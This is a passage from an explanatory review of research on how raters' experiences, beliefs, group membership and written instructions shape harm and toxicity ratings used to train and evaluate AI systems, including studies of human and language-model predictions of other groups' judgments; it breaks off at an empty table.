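Group membership is only a rough guide to a rater's experiences. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked raters about their experiences directly. They had 17,280 Americans rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan, then estimated how each rater characteristic changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant.

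| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Had been a target of toxic content | Had not | 1.483 |
| Had witnessed toxic content | Had not | 0.780 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.126 |
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 |

A person who would otherwise call 30% of comments toxic would call 39% toxic if they had been a target. Having seen toxic content had the opposite effect, which fits the earlier evidence on desensitisation. The odds of calling a comment toxic would be 1.483 × 0.780 = 1.16 times as high for someone with both experiences as for someone with neither, so having seen toxic content would offset most of the effect of being a target.

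However, participants answered the questions about harassment after rating the comments. Someone who has just called a dozen comments toxic might be more willing to count an old argument as abuse. The comments also weren't chosen to match the raters, so the higher ratings from LGBTQ+ people and former targets show that they were stricter about content in general, not about attacks on people like themselves in particular. Very religious people were even stricter. Kumar and colleagues found no detectable difference between men and women.

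*PluriHarms* (2026), a more recent benchmark of human judgments about harm from AI, found instead that people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings. Being a target and being a bystander may have opposite effects, as in the earlier survey, so answers to a single question about exposure could be associated with higher or lower ratings, depending on which experience is more common among the raters.

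Raters' beliefs can matter more than their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. Black raters gave those five an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters gave them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ detectably in how racist they rated the posts.

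The participants also completed a scale of racist beliefs, which covered resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. Scores on this scale correlated at −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness and −0.57 with ratings of racism. Squaring −0.51 shows that these beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation between raters in how offensive they found the posts. The rater's race, converted to the same measure, accounted for about 1%, partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, raters with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, but the rater's race had no detectable link to the ratings.

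Raters who held racist beliefs were lenient about racism but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic, even though these posts were not attacks on anyone. A developer who raised all of such a rater's scores to correct for the leniency would also raise the scores for Black people's ordinary speech.

Sap and colleagues also found that ratings of offensiveness correlated more strongly with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.45) than with altruism (0.38) or empathy (0.29). A low estimate of the harm may therefore explain lenient ratings somewhat better than a lack of concern for other people. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same person can score highly on all three measures, and participants completed them after rating the posts.

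### When raters have their experience in mind

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) found in a small study, *Activating the Annotator*, that recruiting people with relevant experience did not by itself change harm ratings. They wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that contained no slurs or open threats. They kept only posts that a person with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read differently from other people, which should have made a difference in ratings easier to find. Half of the 104 raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion.

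Those raters found the posts more relevant to them than the others did, with an average of 3.38 out of 5 compared with 2.97. The two groups' harm ratings did not differ detectably (p = 0.61). But a comparison of 52 people with 52 others has only about a one in three chance of detecting a gap of 0.30 standard deviations, the size that Sap and colleagues found between Black and White raters.

Sixty of the raters also had a short conversation with a chatbot before they started. It asked about their own experiences in connection with a story on the same subject, then turned their answers into a first-person account that they could reread while rating. These raters gave the posts an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. The difference was larger among raters who had not had the experience the researchers screened for (0.40 points) than among those who had (0.28).

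This resembles the torture experiments described earlier, in which people judged a pain worse while feeling a mild version of it, but not a few minutes later. Perhaps a matched rater working quickly through a list of items uses the same dictionary definition of hate speech as everyone else, and draws on personal experience only when something brings it to mind.

Raters may instead have taken the conversation as a hint that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues argue against this because raters disagreed more after the conversation, whereas a hint should have pushed everyone in the same direction. That isn't conclusive, since a hint that influenced only some raters would also increase disagreement. Their results for posts about gender are harder to explain this way. The average rating hardly changed (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), but the ratings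 became much more varied, so some raters must have moved down while others moved up.

### Different scores or a different order

A group that gives higher scores might just use bigger numbers for the same impressions. The image study described earlier, which balanced raters across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, is detailed enough to explore this. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, reports average scores for personal harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85.

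These averages cover all the images, not only those about the rater's own group. Wang and colleagues found that images depicting women were not the reason women gave higher scores. Women's higher scores therefore do not simply reflect raters recognising attacks on their own group.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety test, with only five raters per image, to see how much the groups' differences would matter in practice. They repeatedly drew five people from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag as unsafe and the others would usually pass. Among the 450 images that involved bias or stereotypes, they found between 24 and 28 such images (about 5% or 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. White raters tended to pass 17 images that the other raters flagged. The researchers had chosen the images because they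 had divided earlier raters, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary material.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the same images to study how well each group's scores follow the severity of a violation. Nobody can observe true severity, so they needed reference labels that marked each image as safe or unsafe. They tried both the verdicts of trained raters who followed written guidelines and the scores of all the ordinary raters outside the group they were evaluating.

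Their measure of order, monotonic precision area, is high if the share of images that are unsafe according to the reference rises with each step up the scale. Their measure of separation, weighted recall area, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose that two raters score 20 images from 0 to 2, and that the reference calls 10 of the images unsafe.

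| Score | Images given this score by each rater | Unsafe images, rater A | Unsafe images, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

For rater A, the share of unsafe images rises with each score, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.0. Monotonic precision area adds up the gain of each score over every lower one, which gives (0.6 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.6) = 1.6. Dividing by 2, the largest possible total on this scale, gives 0.8. For rater B, the share rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and then falls to 0.6, so the sum is (1.0 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 1.0) = 0.8, which divided by 2 gives 0.4. Weighted recall area differs much less between the raters, at 0.74 for rater A and 0.64 for rater B. Rater B can tell safe images from unsafe ones fairly well, but a score of 2 from rater B doesn't indicate a worse image than a score of 1.

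Measured against the trained raters' verdicts, Latinx and East Asian raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did, but scored lowest on order. Measured against the other ordinary raters, Black raters scored lowest on both separation and order.

This suggests that Black raters' higher averages reflect more than a habit of choosing higher numbers. In simulations, Mishra and colleagues moved many of a rater's scores down the scale, and the measure of order hardly changed. So a group that only used the scale differently should still have put the images in much the same order as everyone else. Careless rating could also produce a low score for order, but it doesn't explain why Black raters agreed with one another more than with other raters.

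Whether a group seems good or bad at judging severity depends on what its ratings are compared with. On images involving bias, Black and Latinx raters followed the trained raters' guidelines more closely than any other ethnic group. A developer who compared Black raters only with the rest of the pool might have dismissed them as unreliable. The guidelines don't measure actual harm either, and trained raters passed many images involving bias that the ordinary raters considered harmful.

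Mishra and colleagues also analysed the comments from Kumar's survey. Raters who were LGBTQ+ or considered religion important agreed less with the rest of the pool about which comments were more toxic than others. These raters also had the highest odds of calling a comment toxic, so they seem not only to have a lower threshold but also to differ on which comments are worst.

### What a gap between groups could mean

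Missed harm is the explanation closest to the hypothesis that raters neglect other people. It predicts that matched raters will give higher scores than other raters to attacks on their own group, but not to other content. Ratings of posts about Asian people fit this prediction, and so do some of the comparisons by Giorgi and colleagues. Women's ratings of images do not, because women also gave higher scores to images that had nothing to do with women.

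Even if the other raters clearly missed a harm, that would not show that they care less. Suvarna and colleagues asked everyone how toxic a post would be to the targeted group, so a wrong answer is an error in estimating the size of the harm. None of these studies tested for a weighting error by comparing the choices of matched and unmatched raters who agreed on how bad a harm was.

Heightened sensitivity, which can sound like a criticism, means that some people react more strongly to the same content. A slur may hurt a person more because people have shouted it at them in the street. Their high score is then accurate, at least for the harm of reading the slur.

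Raters outside the targeted group can also be oversensitive. In the image study, White women often justified their scores by the possible effect on other people. One worried that a picture of poverty might offend Argentinians. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues suggest that this concern may lead raters to overestimate harm. Their evidence is thin, since only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment and a language model summarised the comments.

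Better knowledge of context could raise or lower matched raters' scores. They may recognise a coded insult that sounds innocent to everyone else, or know that a word which sounds like a slur is a greeting between friends. If the groups disagree because some raters lack context, giving everyone the context should reduce the disagreement. Suvarna and colleagues tested something like this by adding an invented comment before and after each post. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. Raters can't learn the history of a phrase from an invented conversation, however, so that knowledge may still matter.

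Members of a group do not all know the same things or draw the same conclusions from them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that communities have reclaimed, criticises comparisons between members and outsiders for treating all members as if they experienced hate in the same way. The image study supports this criticism. Black raters' agreement was only 0.26 with one another and 0.23 with everyone else, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *PluriHarms*, all rater characteristics and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation in harm ratings.

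Differences in how raters use the scale are the easiest explanation to correct for, but the correction can remove real information. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports scores from the collection of posts that Giorgi and colleagues used, adjusted for each rater's severity. The average was 0.07 for White raters and 0.03 for the others, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of about 2.3. But if members of a group consistently give higher scores because they notice more harm, the adjustment removes that difference as if it were only severity.

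To test which pool's ratings produce the best toxicity detector, Goyal and colleagues trained a detector on each pool's ratings and measured how often it scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one.

| Test set | Trained on control pool | Trained on LGBTQ pool | Trained on African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

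The LGBTQ pool's ratings produced the best detector for the hate speech cases and the worst for the news comments. The African American pool's ratings did the reverse, so neither pool was better overall. Other people had decided which comments in the test sets were toxic, so a detector would have scored lower for recognising harm that those people had overlooked.

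## Asking raters how other people would judge

Matched raters can be hard to find, so researchers sometimes ask whoever is available to predict how other people would judge an item. They call this perspective-taking, or vicarious annotation. If raters tend to overlook harm to people unlike themselves, their predictions of harm should be too low. The evidence is mixed. Raters in one large study thought other people would find AI-generated images more harmful than the raters themselves did. But when researchers compared predictions about online comments with the ratings of the group in question, the predictions were too low on average.

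### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The large study is the image study described earlier, in which each person scored about 50 of 1,000 images on a scale from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues compared raters' personal scores with their scores for others. In every group, the scores for others were higher on average.

| Raters | How harmful they found the images | How harmful they thought others would | Excess over the pool's own average (0.87) |
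|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.36 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

These averages exclude "unsure" answers and are slightly lower than those in the earlier paper on the same data. About 79% of raters gave others a higher average than themselves, 11% gave a lower one, and 10% gave the same. Almost a quarter put others more than half a point higher, while only two people put themselves that much higher.

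The raters' scores for themselves allow a rough check on their predictions for other people. With the five ethnic groups weighted equally, raters gave the images an average of 0.87 for themselves and predicted an average of 1.17 for others. If they were thinking of people like the rest of the pool, they overestimated by 0.3 points. Every ethnic group except White raters predicted an average above 1.09, the highest average any group gave for itself.

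The gap between a group's own scores and its predictions of other people's scores is a poor guide to how well the group understands others. White raters had a larger gap (0.34) than Black raters (0.14), but White raters' predictions were the closest to what the pool reported. Black raters' gap was small because their own scores were high.

Wang and colleagues tested whether women and non-White raters had smaller gaps because they reacted strongly to images of people like themselves. When they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between men's and women's gaps fell only slightly, from 0.155 to 0.140. When they removed the 200 images about race or nationality, the difference between the gaps of White and other raters went from 0.071 to 0.074. So the subject of the images does not explain the pattern.

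A rater's identity did matter a great deal for one image, whose prompt involved the n-word. Every Black rater labelled the image safe, and every other rater labelled it unsafe. Comments on other images show that people often judged the prompt as well as the image. Perhaps the non-Black raters were reacting to the word, while the Black raters judged only what the image showed.

The wording of the question may also have raised the scores. The instructions read, "How harmful or offensive would any other people find this image". Suppose that of ten viewers, six would score an image 0, three would score it 1 and one would score it 4. The average is 0.7, but a rater who takes "any" literally could correctly answer 4. Some raters did think about especially vulnerable viewers. One mentioned women who had experienced sexual harassment at work, and another people who had witnessed the 11 September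 2001 attacks.

Because the question named no particular group, Wang and colleagues could not determine whether different groups of raters imagined different people, or imagined the same people and disagreed about how sensitive they were. The question also covered only other people's opinion of the image, so the answers could miss harm to the person shown in it. For example, a convincing fake photograph of a man taking a bribe could ruin him even if nobody who saw it found it offensive.

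### Third-person perception

Raters might also give others higher scores because of third-person perception, the belief that media content affects other people more than oneself. If so, the higher scores reflect raters' flattering view of themselves rather than concern for others.

The effect is well established. A meta-analysis from 2000 combined 121 comparisons from 32 studies and found an average effect of r = 0.50, which the usual formula converts to a gap of about 1.15 standard deviations. The effect was larger in non-random samples than in random ones, and people who sign up for paid online studies are not a random sample. A larger meta-analysis, *Understanding the third-person perception* (2008), covered 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found that the effect was robust and did not depend on research procedures. The effect varied with how desirable the content's influence seemed,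 how vulnerable the other people were, how similar they were to the person answering, and how likely they were to see the content. Raters in the image study had to make their own assumptions about all of these.

The gap between people's answers about themselves and about others probably doesn't arise from comparing themselves with others when they answer both questions side by side. In one experiment, some participants answered only about themselves, some only about others, and some about both. Their estimates were consistent across the three conditions.

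Even so, third-person perception does not explain all of the image scores well. Most research on it is about influence, such as whether an advertisement persuades people. Someone who thinks a racist stereotype easily persuades the public should expect other people to find it less offensive, not more. The explanation works better for distress, since a rater may feel able to cope with a bloody picture but doubt that others could. If so, the gap between the two scores should be larger for gory images than for stereotypes.

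### Checking predictions against a group's own ratings

To check a prediction properly, researchers have to name a group and then ask its members. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, did this with 120 social media comments, half directed at women and half at men. First, 546 people gave their own ratings of comments, until at least 50 women and 50 men had rated each one. The researchers used the share of women who called a comment toxic or very toxic as the correct answer for women, and the share of men who did so as the correct answer for men. Another 258 people then predicted these shares.

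In earlier studies of vicarious annotation, raters gave a single label for a whole group, as if all its members agreed. Duan and colleagues asked raters for a percentage instead, so a rater could say that 60% of women would object to a comment.

Predictions tended to be too low for comments that at least half of the group found toxic, and too high for the rest. When every answer cost the same, the group's own ratings gave smaller errors than predictions did at any budget. Predictions varied less from person to person than direct ratings, but not by enough to make up for their bias.

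People were better at predicting the views of their own gender. They also did better when they had to predict for both women and men at once, perhaps because this made them think about how the two might differ.

Predictions were more useful when members of the group were expensive to recruit. If a woman's rating costs ten times as much as a man's prediction of what women think, a developer can buy either one rating or ten predictions for the same money. At that budget, the ten predictions were more accurate. With a large enough budget, it was again better to ask women directly.

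Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, extended this experiment with 97 non-binary participants. As the hypothesis predicts, human predictors on average underestimated the share of each group (women, men and non-binary people) who would call a comment toxic. This is an estimation error, since nobody had to weigh a group's discomfort against anything else. The predictors included members of the groups, so unfamiliarity with a group may not fully explain the error.

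The benchmark for non-binary people is less reliable than the other two. Each comment had about 15 direct ratings from non-binary people, compared with about 54 each from women and men. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 15 ratings has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

### How the error changes with more predictions

Amin and colleagues give a formula for the average squared error when k people each make a prediction and a developer takes the mean:

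error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, the difference between the average prediction and the true share. V is the variance of individual predictions around the average prediction. γ is the correlation between different people's deviations from that average, which could come from shared norms or shared media. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The middle term, γV, is called the correlation floor because adding more predictors from the same pool cannot remove it.

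For example, suppose 90% of women would call a comment toxic. Each woman answers yes or no, so the variance of a single rating is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Women's ratings have no bias, because they define the correct answer. The other values in the table are invented, with men predicting 65% on average and a language model predicting 75%.

| Method | Bias | V | γ | Error with 1 answer | Error with 10 answers | Error with unlimited answers |
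|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's own ratings | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| Men's predictions | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1125 | 0.0765 | 0.0725 |
| A model's predictions | −0.15 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0235 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |

With ten men, the error is 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05/10 = 0.0765. This is better than one woman's rating but worse than two, whose error is 0.045. No number of men would do as well as two women. As in the results of Duan and colleagues, direct ratings have a lower error than the same number of predictions, and predictions do better only when the developer can afford very few direct ratings.

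Amin and colleagues divide the bias into a predictor's error about who belongs to the group and their error about how those people would react. Suppose a man underestimates how many women have experienced harassment, which lowers his prediction by 0.1, and also applies his own higher threshold for offence, which lowers it by another 0.1. His squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, twice the 0.02 he would get by squaring each error separately and adding the results. If one error had raised his prediction by 0.1 instead, the two would have cancelled out.

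They expect people's errors to reinforce each other in this way, because the same social circle shapes both whom a person knows and how that person judges things. As expected, people made larger errors when predicting the views of another gender than when predicting those of their own. The increase was largest when women predicted men's views, and smaller when men predicted women's. The experiment measured only the total error, so it can't show that the two parts reinforced each other.

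A developer can reduce the bias by adding a few direct ratings. Duan and colleagues assume that each predictor has a typical error for toxic comments and another for harmless ones. Their algorithm first estimates each comment's true share, uses these estimates to calculate each predictor's typical errors, subtracts those errors from the predictions, and repeats. From predictions alone, it can detect that one predictor guesses lower than the others, but not that all of them guess too low.

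The direct ratings supply the missing information. At one stage, the algorithm replaces the estimate for each comment with

new estimate = α × (share of direct ratings that say toxic) + (1 − α) × old estimate

If α is 0.3 and the old estimate is 0.65, one woman's rating of "toxic" raises it to 0.755, and a rating of "not toxic" lowers it to 0.455. One rating gives very little information about one comment, but the algorithm averages each predictor's errors over many comments, so much of the noise cancels out. With a limited budget, combining many cheap predictions with one to three direct ratings per comment gave the most accurate results. This suggests that developers who want to correct other people's predictions should spread scarce matched raters thinly over many items.

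### Predictions by language models

Language models can make the same predictions. Amin and colleagues found that a single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings. The result in the table above is similar, with an error of 0.0235 for the model and 0.0225 for four women.

The models' answers varied little when the researchers repeated the question, and the models were usually less biased than human predictors. Some models overestimated how many people would call a comment toxic, perhaps because safety training had made them cautious. Bias still limits the models' usefulness, and asking the same model again hardly helps. Averaging the answers of models from different families reduced the error a little, but the best single model often did better than the average.

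Results also depended on the model and the prompt. Definitions of toxicity and its levels generally improved the predictions of one family of models, but three worked examples made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

For narrower groups, the researchers used DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that each have more than 100 direct safety ratings. They had 16 models predict the views of college-educated people, then of college-educated women, and then of college-educated Black and Latino women. Errors grew at each step for all 16 models. The models also generally predicted the views of smaller racial groups less accurately than those of White people.

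Part of this increase may come from the benchmark, because a narrower group leaves fewer direct ratings of each conversation. If only ten people in the group rated a conversation, the "true" share would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. But several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those with no education beyond high school. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain plenty of material from these men.

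Models sometimes did worse when they reasoned before answering. For a comment that included the phrase "men are trash", a reasoning model predicted that 42% of non-binary people would call it toxic, because they are not men and so were not the target. But 89% did. The model had reasoned about whether the comment attacked the group, when the task was to predict how its members would react. People could make the same mistake if they apply a written rule instead of thinking about how someone would feel.

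This kind of reasoning tended to lower the models' estimates, which made the estimates that had been too high more accurate. Non-binary raters called an average of 63% of the comments toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B predicted 79%, so lowering its estimate made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B predicted 61% and GPT-5.4 nano 59%, so lower estimates made them less accurate.

A model can have a small average error without capturing what is distinctive about a group. Its predictions may only reflect that most people object to slurs and few object to compliments. To test for this, Amin and colleagues compared the predicted differences between groups with the actual differences on each comment. A predictor who gave every group the same number would get no credit in this comparison.

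For differences between women and men, the best model reached a correlation of 0.34 and people predicting their own gender's views reached 0.27, a gap that could be due to chance. For differences between men and non-binary people, human predictors reached 0.31, while several models reached only 0.05 to 0.08. Even the human figure corresponds to about a tenth of the variation. If a developer consults a group because it may notice harm that others miss, this test is more relevant than average error, and models look worse on it.

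### Predicting what offends political opponents

Perspective-taking is hard across political groups, because their members often dislike one another. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The 753 raters were Democrats, Republicans and Independents in roughly equal numbers. They rated how offensive they found each comment and predicted how offensive members of the other two groups would find it.

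The researchers compared the groups' majority verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The table covers the 1,110 comments on general political topics. The third column shows how well one group predicted another group's verdicts. The last column shows how well the two groups agreed when each gave only its own view.

| Group predicting | Group whose view they predicted | Agreement of the prediction with that group's view | Agreement of the predictors' own view with it |
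|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Perspective-taking hardly helped, with an average gain of less than 0.01. A developer who wanted to know what offends Republicans would have learned almost as much by asking Democrats what offends Democrats as by asking them what offends Republicans.

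For 600 comments about abortion, perspective-taking lowered agreement. Independents and Republicans had fairly similar views of these comments, with an agreement of 0.36. But agreement fell to 0.15 when Independents predicted what would offend Republicans, and to 0.18 when Republicans predicted what would offend Independents. Both groups seem to have imagined differences that did not exist.

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. On general topics, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans. On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions had essentially no agreement with what Democrats said (−0.05 and 0.00). A developer who treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality would have trusted these predictions.

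The image study may have a milder version of this problem. Its published agreement scores are higher for harm to others (0.66) than for harm to oneself (0.57), although the paper's text gives the opposite order. If the scores are correct, raters agreed more about what others would think than about what they thought themselves, even though their predictions were higher than their own pool's actual ratings.

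Kappa does not measure whether the predictions about politics were too high or too low. A majority verdict from as few as six members of a party is unstable. The pay of 10 cents per comment also gave raters little reason to think hard. On comments about guns, agreement was close to zero for almost every pair of groups, even when raters reported their own views, so those comments provide little evidence about perspective-taking.

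Weerasooriya and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as a predictor, and its answers agreed more with automatic classifiers than with people. Newer models would probably do better, but Amin and colleagues warn against assuming that their results for toxicity also hold for contested political questions.

### Why the errors go in both directions

The raters in the image study seem to have predicted too much harm, and the human predictors in the toxicity experiments predicted too little. This could be largely because people who are unsure what others think give answers near the middle of the scale, which are too high for mild items and too low for severe ones. Physicians' estimates of pain also stayed closer to the middle than their patients' reports did.

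Raters gave the images an average personal score of 0.87, well below the scale's midpoint of 2. If they moved every prediction a quarter of the way towards the midpoint, the average would become 0.87 + 0.25 × (2 − 0.87) = 1.15, close to the 1.17 they predicted for others. For the toxic comments, the same habit would turn a true share of 90% into a prediction of 80%, and a true share of 10% into 20%. Duan and colleagues observed errors in these directions.

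The quarter was chosen to fit the average in the image study, so the match does not confirm the explanation. Comparing the scores image by image would be a better test. If raters stay near the middle of the scale, their scores for others should be higher than the pool's personal scores for mild images and lower for the worst ones. If they consider themselves tougher than other people, or picture the most sensitive viewer, their scores for others should be higher for severe images too, unless the personal scores are already near the top of the scale.

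The difference in wording probably matters too, because a rater estimating what percentage of women would object has to consider women who would not mind, whereas a rater asked about "any other people" can think of a single person who would be very upset.

Naming a group does not always make raters' predictions too low. In Suvarna and colleagues' study of machine-written posts, raters amplified harm more often than they missed it. Raters in that study gave one verdict on behalf of the group, not a percentage, and most of the groups were ethnic or religious. But posts about women followed the same pattern, so the choice of groups can't be the whole explanation.

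This makes a uniform correction risky. Suppose a developer adds 10 percentage points to every prediction because people underestimate harm. If predictions are really a quarter of the way from the true share to 50%, a prediction of 80% correctly becomes 90%, but a prediction of 20% becomes 30% when the true share is 10%. The right correction would move each prediction away from 50%, to 50% + (prediction − 50%) / 0.75. The developer would need direct ratings from a particular group's members, on both mild and severe items, to find out whether this pattern holds for that group and how strong it is.

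## What instructions tell raters to consider

In the prediction experiments, raters were asked to think about a named group. In ordinary rating work, they depend on the developer's instructions to know whose harm counts. Omission happens when those instructions leave out the people who bear the harm, even if the company defines harm very broadly.

### Published rating instructions

OpenAI published part of its rating instructions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The instructions defined a harmless output as one that caused no physical, psychological or social harm to people, no damage to property or the environment, and no harm to institutions that human wellbeing depends on. This definition covers harm to the neighbour accused of theft.

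The instructions protected the neighbour less when raters had to make trade-offs. OpenAI told raters that harmlessness and truthfulness usually mattered more than helpfulness. But it also told them to prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less harmless or truthful, unless the stakes were high, as in medical advice or a loan application. When two outputs were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways, raters had to ask which was more likely to harm an "end user". OpenAI defined this term as "the people who will be most impacted by the task". A careful rater could therefore have included the neighbour, but one who took "end user" in its usual sense would have considered only the person making the request.

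For borderline cases, the guiding principle was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". A rater who applies this test to the neighbour example takes the place of the person who wants the accusation. The rater then leaves out the harm to the neighbour and picks the accusation 88% of the time instead of 27%. The broad definition should stop many raters before they apply this test, but it won't stop one who thinks the harm is slight.

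Raters also ticked boxes for particular problems, including violent content, harmful advice and denigration of a protected class. None of the boxes clearly fits a false accusation against one ordinary man. In a survey of the raters, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. But clear instructions can still leave out some of the people who might be harmed, so this agreement is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

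These instructions were for final evaluations. When raters labeled training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Harm to third parties therefore counted for less in the training ratings than in the final evaluations. OpenAI was considering changing this by training models to refuse some requests, but worried that the models would also refuse innocent ones.

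OpenAI's more recent public policy, the *Model Spec* (2025), mentions third parties directly. It describes how the company's models should behave, and its goals include preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents these goals as high-level intent, which the company supplements with guidance on trade-offs. The goals alone do not specify how much benefit to a user should be given up to prevent harm to a stranger.

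The Model Spec is a policy for models and does not contain the questions that OpenAI asks its raters. A company could have a policy that protects third parties and a rating form that never mentions them. Research teams are often more open about their questions. In 2025, the image study asked raters how harmful other people would find a picture, and the study of machine-written posts asked how toxic a post would be to the targeted group. Both questions ask raters to judge the effect on other people rather than on themselves. These few examples can't show how often commercial rating forms leave out third parties.

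### The rater's own view or a written rule

A developer can ask raters for their own opinions or have them all apply a single belief, which the developer writes into the guidelines as a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive.

To compare them, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance.

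| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters agreed only when they had the detailed guidelines. Those given only a short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Adding the words "or other people" to a one-line definition of harm would probably leave most raters using their own standards.

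Ratings from a descriptive question reflect any bias the pool has against absent people. If only some raters neglect the neighbour, their disagreement with the others gives the developer a reason to investigate, but that sign is missing if nearly all of them neglect him. A rule specifies whose harm counts instead of leaving that to the rater, so it can include the neighbour in every rating or exclude him from every rating. The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming raters follow the rules exactly.

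| Instruction | Chance of choosing the accusation | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view (half count his harm in full, half ignore it) | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Count the neighbour's harm in full | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Consider only the user | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Raters agree most under the rule that ignores the neighbour, because the choice is easier when they don't have to consider him. Developers who judge their guidelines by how much raters agree could end up preferring guidelines that ignore other people.

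Röttger and colleagues point out that written rules have an advantage because outsiders can read them and object. But they warn that guidelines may leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them. Even very long guidelines have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

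Röttger and colleagues also criticise projects that don't address raters' subjectivity, because the resulting data neither captures the range of people's views nor reflects one view consistently. The InstructGPT instructions have some of this problem because they combine a written definition of harm with a test of what the rater would personally like to receive.

Even with good rules, developers usually can't tell which rule a rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes a method of recording the relevant guidelines for each item along with the label. If raters rarely cited the rule about third parties on posts that named a private person, the developer would have evidence of neglect that the labels alone could not provide.

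### Lessons about bias and demands for reasons

Instructions can also warn raters about their own biases. Lu and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which a "decider" took either less money from participants than from a better typist, which was unfair, or more, which was fair. The abstract gives the sample as 668 people, but the correct figure appears to be 688, since 784 people were recruited and 96 were excluded, and the statistical tests imply the same number.

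After the typing task, half the participants read a short lesson that explained self-interest bias and told them to judge people by whether their actions broke a norm such as fairness. They then marked two statements about the lesson as true or false; 93% got one right and 96% got the other right. Both statements were true, so someone who agreed with everything would also have passed.

| Group | Moral score for the unfair decider who favoured them | Moral score for the fair decider who cost them money |
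|---|---|---|
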